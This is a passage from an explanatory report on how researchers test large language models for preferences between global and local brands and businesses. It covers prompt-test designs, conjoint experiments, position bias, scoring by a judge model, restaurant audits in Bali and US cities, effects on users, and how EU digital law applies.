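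The test also pairs each language with one country, such as Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic, so an answer that suits a user in Mexico or Egypt counts as wrong. The original model scored lowest on local questions in these two languages, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct for another country.

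## How can a prompt test tell the explanations apart?

A prompt test can separate the explanations for a preference by changing one detail at a time and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. There are five main explanations for a preference for global brands, and each needs its own comparison:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The words "global" and "local" sound good or bad | The same shoe labelled "global", labelled "local" and without a label | The answer changes with the label |
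| The name is familiar | A real name and an invented name on the same shoe, then a global and a local brand that the model knows equally well | The real name beats the invented one, but the two well-known brands do equally well |
| The brand's country has a good or bad image | The same invented brand, described as Italian or as Nigerian | The answer changes with the brand's country |
| The model assumes an American user | The same question with no country, with "I live in the United States" and with "I live in Nigeria" | The first two prompts get the same answer and the Nigerian one a different answer |
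| The products differ in quality | The same brands with their true prices and ratings, then with identical ones | The preference disappears when the details are identical |

The quality comparison can't fully rule out quality as the reason for a preference. A model may have learned that Nikes last longer than their rating suggests, so it could still prefer them for their quality when the ratings are equal.

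A brand's fame and its country's image are also hard to separate, because many of the famous brands come from rich countries. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them for universities by combining high and low prestige with developed and developing countries. High prestige raised the models' scores by 0.185 points, and being in a developed country raised them by 0.126. The paper concludes that prestige matters 1.5 times as much, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.093 to 0.275 and 0.037 to 0.218). It also tested only one university per combination, such as MIT or Mexico's UNAM, so a peculiarity of one university could have produced either effect.

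### A complete test on running shoes

Suppose that each prompt describes two pairs of running shoes with the same price, rating and number of reviews. One pair always has the same invented brand and no label. The other pair, the test shoe, is where the changes happen. Four details vary:

- the test shoe's label ("a global brand", "a local brand" or none)
- its name (Nike or a second invented name)
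- the user's country ("I live in Nigeria" or nothing)
- the task (pick a positive or negative adjective for the test shoe, or choose which pair to buy)

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A test that covers them all is called a full factorial design. The table shows how many of 100 answers in each combination favoured the test shoe, either by describing it with a positive adjective or by choosing it. The numbers in the table are invented.

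| Test shoe | Describe, no country | Describe, Nigeria | Choose, no country | Choose, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike, "global" | 88 | 86 | 92 | 68 |
| Nike, no label | 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Nike, "local" | 72 | 74 | 88 | 72 |
| Invented, "global" | 78 | 80 | 54 | 46 |
| Invented, no label | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Invented, "local" | 62 | 60 | 46 | 54 |

A main effect is the difference that one detail makes on average, across all combinations of the others:

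Main effect of the label = average for "global" − average for "local" = 74 − 66 = 8 points

Main effect of the name = average for Nike − average for the invented name = 80 − 60 = 20 points

An interaction measures how much the effect of one detail depends on another. For the label and the task, it is:

Effect of the label when describing = 83 − 67 = 16 points

Effect of the label when choosing = 65 − 65 = 0 points

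Interaction = 16 − 0 = 16 points

Neither task therefore shows the main effect of 8 points. These results would support the first explanation, that the words sound good or bad, but only for descriptions. When the model describes shoes without a label, they average 75, halfway between 83 for "global" and 67 for "local", so "global" raises the score as much as "local" lowers it.

In the choosing task, the effect of zero is an average of two opposite results. The "global" shoes lead by 73 to 67 when the prompt names no country, and the "local" ones lead by 63 to 57 when it names Nigeria. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggested that naming a country causes this kind of reversal. The task stays the same here, so if the reversal is real, only the country could have caused it. But the interaction of 12 points could be chance, because its margin of error is also about 12 points. Even 800 answers are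 too few to settle this, since measuring an interaction takes much more data than measuring a main effect.

The effect of the name also depends on the country. When the prompt names no country, Nike beats the invented name by 90 to 50. When the prompt says the user lives in Nigeria, Nike leads by only 70 to 50. An assumed American user could explain the 20 points Nike loses, and familiarity could explain the 20-point lead that remains. To test the first explanation, the researcher would add "I live in the United States" to the prompt. If Nike stayed at 90, the model had probably been assuming an American user. If Nike dropped to 70 again, mentioning any country has this effect.

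The test would not settle what explains the remaining 20 points, which could also reflect Nike's worldwide reach or beliefs about its quality. Testing the effect of the image of the brand's country would require a fifth detail in the prompt. "Nike (a local brand)" is false for most users, and a model might respond to the contradiction, so the results for the invented name are a better measure of the label's effect.

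Leaving out a combination can spoil a comparison. Jeripity Venkata collected English answers without a stated country only for the United States. Comparing them with the answers for all ten countries therefore mixes the effect of naming a country with differences between the countries.

### Conjoint experiments

Each added detail multiplies the number of combinations. A conjoint experiment avoids testing them all by giving each product random attributes and estimating the effect of each attribute from thousands of choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) varied seven hotel attributes, which allow 432 versions of a single hotel. Twelve models each chose from 3,024 sets of five hotels with invented names. Two of the three researchers work for a travel company.

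The main measure is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in a hotel's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. With five hotels, the average chance is 20%. These are some of the effects:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
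| "Part of a major international hotel chain" instead of "Independently operated hotel" | −1.8 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −3.7 |

Because price varied too, the researchers could convert the other effects into dollars. Raising a hotel's price by $120 lowered its score by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar. Being listed first added 2.9 points compared with the average of the other places, equivalent to about $12 a night (2.9 / 0.25). That figure assumes that every dollar has the same effect, but the first $60 lowered the score by 21.4 points and the next $60 by only 8.7. Being first was therefore worth about $8 a night at the cheap end and $20 at the expensive end.

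The chain result is close to a test of the words "global" and "local" in a buying task, and the effect is small. A chain hotel had about a 19% chance of being chosen, and an independent one about 21%. Real chain names seem to have a different effect. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models choices between real New York hotels. Of the 23 models whose choices depended on the hotels, 11 preferred all five large chains to comparable independents, and 7 still did after Kireyev accounted for the neighbourhood. By that estimate, GPT-5.4 would choose a Wyndham hotel over an otherwise equal independent about 77% of the time.

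Familiarity could explain the contrast, since "Wyndham" is a specific name that appears in the models' training data and "a major international hotel chain" is a generic description. But the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and a regression may not account for every difference between real hotels. Running the named and unnamed versions on the same models would be a better test.

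Baig and colleagues used 40 invented names, such as Hotel Arden, that should have been neutral, but the names had a statistically significant, though probably small, effect on the choices. A test of familiarity should therefore use many invented names, because a single one might happen to sound expensive or cheap.

Asking the models for their reasons is a poor substitute for an experiment. One model mentioned whether the hotel was independent or part of a chain in up to 55% of its reasons, although this attribute accounted for only 2% of the total influence of all attributes across the models. Position in the list accounted for 4%, but the models mentioned it in almost none of their reasons.

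### Options the model would never have named

A conjoint experiment shows how a model chooses among the options in the prompt, but without those options, models would never mention many local businesses. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) tested this by listing all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars that could be found in two areas of Bali, then asking four assistants with web search 96 questions, repeated to give 2,208 answers. The assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues.

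After accounting for factors such as the number of reviews, Pitenin detected no link between a venue's star rating and whether the assistants recommended it. Venues with their own website had nearly twice the odds of being recommended (an odds ratio of 1.92). Among the venues that appeared in an answer, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. A conjoint experiment could find that ratings matter a great deal without explaining why most venues are missing.

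Pitenin did not vary the venues' attributes at random, so a website may just be a sign of a larger or better-run business. The study's funder, Norly, also has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, a test of brand bias needs both methods, a free question and a fixed list.

### The order of the options

Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested, all small open models, chose the first hotel 88 to 100% of the time, regardless of which hotels were offered. Drawing answers at random instead of taking the most probable one changed this in only one of them, and that model's choices then had little to do with the hotels. Larger models can have the problem too. In the conjoint experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also reports strong position effects in shopping agents, which differed between models and persisted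 when the prompt changed.

The usual way to remove position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. But a model that always takes the first option will then choose Nike exactly half the time, which looks like fairness between brands even though its choices don't depend on brand. Researchers should therefore also report how often the model chose the same brand in both orders.

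Position bias also depends on the task. Kireyev's five models included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and models with the same names were used in the 2024 brand experiments. Their brand choices in those experiments depended on the options, since a model that chose by position alone would have had a tau near zero on shuffled items.

### Forced choices, free answers and refusals

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is strict, since it equals only about a third of a step on the four-point answer scale, but a study that ranks countries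 by their similarity to a model depends on differences of this size.

They also tested whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others, as earlier research had suggested. GPT-4o ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when the researchers added that option.

Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced choice created the preference. The neutral option may instead have hidden a weak preference. For brands, the better format depends on the use. A shopping agent has to buy something, so a forced choice is realistic, but a chatbot can tell a user that both shoes are fine.

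Free answers avoid the problem of fixed options. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) asked five models to answer as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States in four formats: fixed options, the same options in reverse order, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and an open question that invited free expression. For English prompts, fixed options gave the closest match to the survey answers in only 33% of cases.

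This figure is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that closed questions are inadequate. With four formats, each would come first in about 25% of cases by chance. The main test had only ten questions, so one answer moved the strict score by ten points and many formats tied. The Bengali results also seem to contain a copying error, because for all five models the scores for the last three formats repeat the English scores for the first three.

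More worryingly, they found that reversing the order of the answer options lowered GPT-4's match with American answers from 73.9% to 49.4%, on a score that gives credit for near misses. Some of that drop may be chance, since the models' answers were partly random, but a test whose scores can change this much can't support fine comparisons between countries.

Refusals can distort a comparison too. About 5 to 7% of the open answers for Germany and the United States contained no usable position, compared with none for Bangladesh. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 32% of questions about names when the prompt stated no country. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 questions about brands and picks the local brand in 40 of the other 68. The local share is 59% of the answers given, but it could have been anywhere from 40% to 72% if the model had answered every question. Stating a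 country may reduce refusals, which could change the local share even if the model's preferences stay the same.

### Rewording and repetition

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Khan and colleagues, who themselves write that such tests are not "fundamentally invalid". The hotel studies provide a partial defence. Baig and colleagues worded the request in nine ways, and the effects they measured had a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points across those wordings. Presenting the hotels as search results changed each effect by at most 1.3 points, and turning randomness off made little difference to the effects relative to price.

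Kireyev's results were less stable. Across four alternative formats, the six models kept roughly the same order when ranked by how much weight they gave to price relative to reviews, but the dollar values varied widely. Phi-4 Mini's answers implied a value of $1,020 for one extra point on a ten-point review scale when it answered directly, and $147 when it reasoned first. A prompt test may therefore measure the direction of a model's preference more reliably than its strength.

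Choices between concrete products may also be more stable than opinions, because the model can compare prices or ratings. But tests of brand bias rely on choices between equally good products, such as two equally good shoes, where the model has much less to compare.

Repeating a question is useful only if the answer can vary. In the hotel experiment, eight of eleven models made the same choice all five times they were given the same set. Asking such a model one question 100 times gives one piece of evidence, not 100, so the margin of error in the running-shoe example would be far too small. Each combination should have 100 different prompts, with varied wordings and invented names.

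Free-form recommendations vary much more. Pitenin measured the overlap between two answers as the number of venues in both divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five venues that share two have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. Repeating the same question gave average overlaps from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini. Rewording it cut Perplexity's overlap from 0.40 to 0.19 but hardly affected Claude's. So one answer that leaves out a local café is almost no evidence of bias.

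*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that results for opinion questions also differed significantly depending on whether researchers took the model's most probable answer or drew one at random, and on whether they asked for reasoning first.

### Scoring by another model

Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge that assigned each open answer to a survey option. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these decisions and found an accuracy of 95.7%. They also compared 100 decisions with those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

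κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A high kappa doesn't prove the judges are right, because two models can make the same mistake.

Even an accurate judge can produce a false finding of bias if its errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose a model names Nike 50 times and Nigerian brands 50 times. A judge that catches every mention of Nike but misses one in five mentions of Nigerian brands is 90% accurate, but it counts 50 mentions of Nike and only 40 of Nigerian brands.

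Matching errors caused a similar problem in the Bali study. The model that extracted the venues found 99.1% of them, and 97.6% of the names it extracted were correct. A separate program then matched the names to the list of venues. With an early version of that program, being listed on Foursquare, a database of places, seemed to raise the odds of a recommendation by 70%. The early version had made more errors for venues that were not on Foursquare. After Pitenin fixed the matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, which was not statistically significant. Anyone who tests for bias against local brands should therefore check the judge's errors separately for local and global names.

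### How quickly results age

When Pitenin repeated some of the Bali questions two weeks later, the new answers overlapped with the old ones about as much as answers from the same week overlapped with each other. Replacing the model is a bigger problem than waiting two weeks. In Kireyev's test, willingness to pay for an extra review point was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest. Models from the same company were also no more alike in their preferences for hotel chains than models from different companies.

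More capable models tended to choose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they favoured low prices or good reviews. A new model will probably choose more consistently than its predecessor, but it may not have the same preference. Researchers can tell whether the two models differ only if they rerun the whole test on both, with the same prompts, settings and judge, while the old one is still available.

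## What are the effects on local businesses and on users?

A skewed answer costs a local business money only if people act on it. Rienecker and colleagues argue that a preference for American names could redirect trade, tourism and student enrolment towards regions that already dominate, but they measured only the answers. The loss depends on three quantities:

Lost sales = people who ask × fall in the chance of being named × sales per person who sees the name

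Audits of assistants measure how likely a business is to be named. There is much less evidence on what people do after reading an answer, and most of it does not cover purchases.

### Cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali

Pitenin's audit of 4,776 venues in Bali started from a list of the whole market, so it could measure what share the four assistants leave out. The 96 questions represented eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker looking for a café and a couple planning a date, with six wordings for each kind in each of the two areas.

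The assistants made 9,791 recommendations but named only 689 venues, and they never recommended the other 85.6% of venues. Many of those were small or new, but the assistants also never recommended 72.6% of the venues with at least 50 Google ratings.

These figures reflect the questions as much as the assistants. A guidebook that listed five venues for each kind of customer in each area would name at most 80 of the 4,776 and leave out over 98%, which readers would not consider a fault. Asking about more kinds of customer would probably have lowered the 85.6%. The recommendations also extended beyond a few popular venues. The most recommended venue, Seniman Coffee, got 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 together got 28.5%.

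### What predicts a mention and what predicts first place

Pitenin describes the differences between venues with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Odds = p / (1 − p)

A venue with a 20% chance of being recommended has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.92 raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.92 = 0.48, which is a chance of 0.48 / 1.48, or 32%. When the chance is small, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two chances. The average venue in the analysis was recommended in about 7 of the 1,104 answers about its area, and an odds ratio of 1.92 would raise that to about 14.

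| Feature of the venue | Odds ratio for being recommended | Odds ratio for coming first in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists its prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Star rating | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |
| Number of review sites and blogs that cover it | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.23 |

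For websites and prices, the ratio compares venues that have the feature with venues that don't. For the other features, it compares venues one standard deviation apart.

Venues with a large online record are more likely to be named, while the star rating matters only for the order in which they appear. Pitenin calls the rating the strongest signal for the order, but the number of reviews has a higher odds ratio on the same scale (1.30 against 1.17). The conclusion that ratings don't help a venue get named is also too strong. Good food may attract more reviews, and the analysis holds the number of reviews constant, so it would miss any help a venue gets this way.

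The study's funder, Norly, sells hospitality businesses tools for managing their reviews and their visibility in AI answers, so it benefits if café owners believe that reviews determine which cafés get named. However, Pitenin published the hypotheses and planned analysis before the main data collection, which makes it harder to pick convenient results.

None of the audit's factors cover whether a venue has branches elsewhere or who owns it, so the 85.6% is not evidence that assistants prefer chains like Starbucks to independent Balinese cafés.

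Users face a different problem when assistants recommend venues that have permanently closed. This happened 93 times, whereas only one recommended name, which appeared ten times, was probably invented. A closed café's reviews and mentions in old blog posts stay online, so the same record that leads assistants to recommend a venue can keep them recommending it after it closes.

### Restaurants in five American cities

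Models invented businesses far more often in an audit of American cities. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each prompt described one of 320 made-up users and asked for ten restaurants within 5 km. On average, 31.1% of the names matched no restaurant in the researchers' database, and the models never mentioned 94.2% of the real restaurants. The models had no web search, but adding it to one of them, GPT-6 Luna, significantly reduced invented restaurants in only two of the five cities.

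Invented restaurants would probably make up less than 31.1% of the recommendations a user sees. The measure counts each different name once, so a real restaurant that a model recommends 300 times has the same weight as an invented one that it recommends once. The database also dates from 2024, so restaurants that opened later would look invented.

Invented names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, Yelp reviews and university graduates. In New York they were rarest in Manhattan, and in Chicago they were generally more common on the poorer South and West Sides than on the North Side. But with the other factors held constant, richer neighbourhoods had more invented names. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because these areas have more niche restaurants that locals know but the web hardly covers.

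Omissions varied much less than inventions. The regression coefficient for the number of visitors was 0.098 for inventions and 0.009 for omissions, and a neighbourhood's income was not significantly linked to omissions. Over 90% of restaurants were missing nearly everywhere, which left little room for differences. Newer models omitted slightly fewer restaurants. GPT-6 Luna left out 91.1%, compared with 97.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

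In a second test, the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants near each neighbourhood and asked them to pick ten. The models no longer invented restaurants, but on average a model still never picked 41.5% of the listed restaurants for any of the 320 users. All five models left out the same 18.8% of restaurants, compared with an expected 2.0% if each model's omissions were unrelated to the others'.

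Chen and colleagues conclude that the models select unevenly even with full information, but the list contained only names and addresses. A model that has learned nothing else about a restaurant has little reason to pick it, so missing knowledge could still explain much of the 41.5%. The missing details also weaken the finding that the number of Yelp reviews predicted a restaurant's selection about fourteen times as strongly as its rating did. This finding resembles the pattern in Bali, but the models could not see the ratings. Adding each restaurant's menu, prices and rating to the list would make the test much more convincing.

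### Chains, independents and the size of the bill

The American study compares chains with independents and found evidence against the idea that models favour global brands. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if 10% of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations instead of people's present habits. The average independent restaurant would gain about $14,300 a year and the average McDonald's would lose about $42,400, so the models are biased against McDonald's relative to what people actually choose.

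The dollar figures are doubtful. The simulation takes visits away from McDonald's in proportion to its current business, but people who want a quick burger seldom ask a chatbot where to eat. Those who do ask might have chosen an independent restaurant anyway. The simulated users were also unlike real diners. As many were 80 or over as were in their thirties, and three-quarters lived outside the neighbourhood.

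The clearest effect on users in this study is on price. The models recommended more expensive restaurants to people with high incomes. This could be good service if the models were matching restaurants to what people could spend, so the researchers repeated the test with the same generous budget for everyone. The typical bill at restaurants suggested to the richest users was still $13.30 higher than at those suggested to the poorest. High-income users who want a cheaper restaurant may therefore have to ask for one.

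### Do people act on recommendations?

Research on review sites shows that online recommendations can affect sales. Pitenin cites a study of Yelp in which an extra star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%, but only for independent restaurants, presumably because people already know what to expect from a chain. If assistants' recommendations have the same effect, being left out hurts an independent restaurant more than a chain.

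For assistants themselves, Pitenin relies on Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, and writes that their results show recommendations moving consumers. They used a panel of people in two English-speaking markets who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main analysis covers cases in which an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had not searched for it, visited its website or looked at it on a retailer's site in the previous week. Iannelli and Ai compared the week after the recommendation with three earlier weeks for the same people:

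| Behaviour | Earlier weeks | Week after a recommendation | Change (points) | Change after a passing mention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 | +1.8 |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Viewed the brand on a retailer's site | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 | +0.3 |

Someone who wants a running watch may ask ChatGPT about watches and also search for Garmin, even if they would have searched for Garmin anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked at searches for rival brands that the same answer did not name. Those rose by only 0.6 points, while searches for the recommended brand rose by 4.4. When the assistant brought up a brand that the user had not mentioned, the increase was 3.4 points.

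These checks rule out a general burst of shopping as the main cause, but the assistant may still have named the brand the person was most likely to look up anyway, because it suited their needs or was the obvious choice. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomised experiment could settle this. The 4.3 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate of the recommendation's effect on Google searches, although some people may have responded in ways the panel did not record, such as buying in a shop.

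One of their supporting results is an artefact. They report that the effect grows to 5.4 points among people with no contact with the brand in the previous 28 days. But the three comparison weeks all fall within those 28 days, so these people's search rate in those weeks is zero by definition, and every later search counts as an increase.

The panel recorded no purchases, but Iannelli and Ai cite earlier work by Kaiser and Schulze, who observed sales that came through ChatGPT links and found that the channel was still small. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how assistants present brands, and they do not disclose the panel's size.

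The effect on a small local firm is uncertain. The increase was no larger for less famous brands, as measured by Wikipedia views, but the researchers had selected brands that were easy to recognise. If the 4.3-point increase were entirely causal, it might also apply to a brand like Keex, the Nigerian shoe brand. In that case, if an assistant recommended Keex to 1,000 people who had had no recent contact with it, about 43 more of them would search for it within a week, and some of those might buy a pair.

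### Writing with AI suggestions

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested the effect on culture in a randomised experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each one by pressing a key.

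The first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. The suggestions became more Indian once a writer had typed enough to give the context. (Sushi is not Western, so "global" describes these defaults better.)

The researchers represented each text's meaning and style as a list of numbers, then measured how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

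When one model helps everybody write, their texts inevitably become somewhat more alike, though not necessarily more Western. The researchers therefore measured how far the model's suggestions moved Indians and Americans towards each other's unaided writing. Indians moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the American style, and Americans moved 0.12 towards the Indian style.

That difference is only weak evidence of a Western shift. The model wrote 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', so it had more opportunity to change the Indians' writing in any direction. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

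Two essays about Diwali by Indian participants show the kind of detail that was lost. One, written without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. The other, written with suggestions, described family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which is accurate, though much of it would fit Christmas equally well.

Evidence that people changed their choices is weaker. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. If three people would have chosen sushi anyway, all three would be in the larger group by chance about one time in five. Indian public figures fell from 54% of choices to 44%, which could also be chance in groups of this size. Agarwal and colleagues warn about the small sample, and did not test whether people's writing or tastes stayed different afterwards.

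The suggestions also helped Indians finish their texts 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Indians accepted more suggestions, however, so each one helped them less.

### When a famous brand is the better answer

A famous brand is a sensible recommendation when a model has no information about the user. Nike sells in most countries and has thousands of reviews, whereas a person outside Nigeria may be unable to buy Keex. Suppose there is evidence that 5% of buyers regret a well-known shoe, but only a rough estimate of 2% to 20% for an unfamiliar one. The well-known shoe is then the safer choice, even though the other might be better. This argument is weaker once the user has stated their country, because the country indicates which local brands they can buy.

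Advice that is sensible for each user can still harm a market. If every assistant recommends only safe choices, a new firm may never get the reviews that would make it one. Chen and colleagues describe, but did not observe, a loop in which overlooked restaurants get fewer visitors and then fewer reviews, so later models recommend them even less.

Web search could break the loop by letting an assistant find a firm that its training text hardly covered. In Bali, the most cited source was the website of Finns, a large beach club, with 5.3% of citations compared with 2.3% for Tripadvisor, but a family café may not be cited as often. In the five American cities, giving GPT-6 Luna web search did not reduce omissions, and it increased them in three.

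Favouring local businesses as a rule has risks too. Models invented more restaurants where online information was sparse, so a model pushed to name obscure local places might invent more of them. A preference for independent businesses can also serve people with little money poorly. Chen and colleagues point out that shifting visits away from fast food could hurt places that serve customers who need cheap meals.

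### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online services, a group with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for and reduce the serious risks they create. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The act does not require assistants to recommend local brands or to give each country an equal share.

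OpenAI will have to assess the risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks listed in the law include harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and a high level of consumer protection. Brand bias isn't named in the list, but consumer protection looks like the closest fit, for instance if an assistant steers people to more expensive products because of their age. A small firm that loses visibility would have a harder case because non-discrimination rules mainly protect individuals. News publishers are in a better position because the law explicitly lists media pluralism.

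Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT is covered by its EU designation as a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says the designation covers retrieval but not chat. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the status of chat as unsettled, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems" and chat may be one. The answer matters for brands because models have strong brand preferences even without web search.

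It is also uncertain how rules on ranking apply to chatbots. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain how their recommender systems work, but ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. Very large search engines must offer a version of their recommender system that doesn't profile the user, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as the output of such a system, and answers produced without profiling might suit users' local circumstances less well.

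An older regulation on how platforms treat businesses also requires transparency about ranking. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists it for repeal, and Renaissance Numérique (2026) reports that the proposal was still under negotiation in mid-June. A third law, the Digital Markets Act, restrains the most powerful platforms. It covers search engines but does not treat generative AI as a separate service, and OpenAI would need a separate designation to come under it. The Act also bans these platforms from favouring their own services, and the EU has applied this ban to Google's search results. Because the ban covers only a company's own services, it would not stop an assistant from favouring Nike over Keex.

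The duty to share data may be the most useful for research on brand bias. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks the law lists. If brand bias counts as one of those risks, the data could show how often users ask for recommendations without saying where they live, which a prompt test cannot measure.
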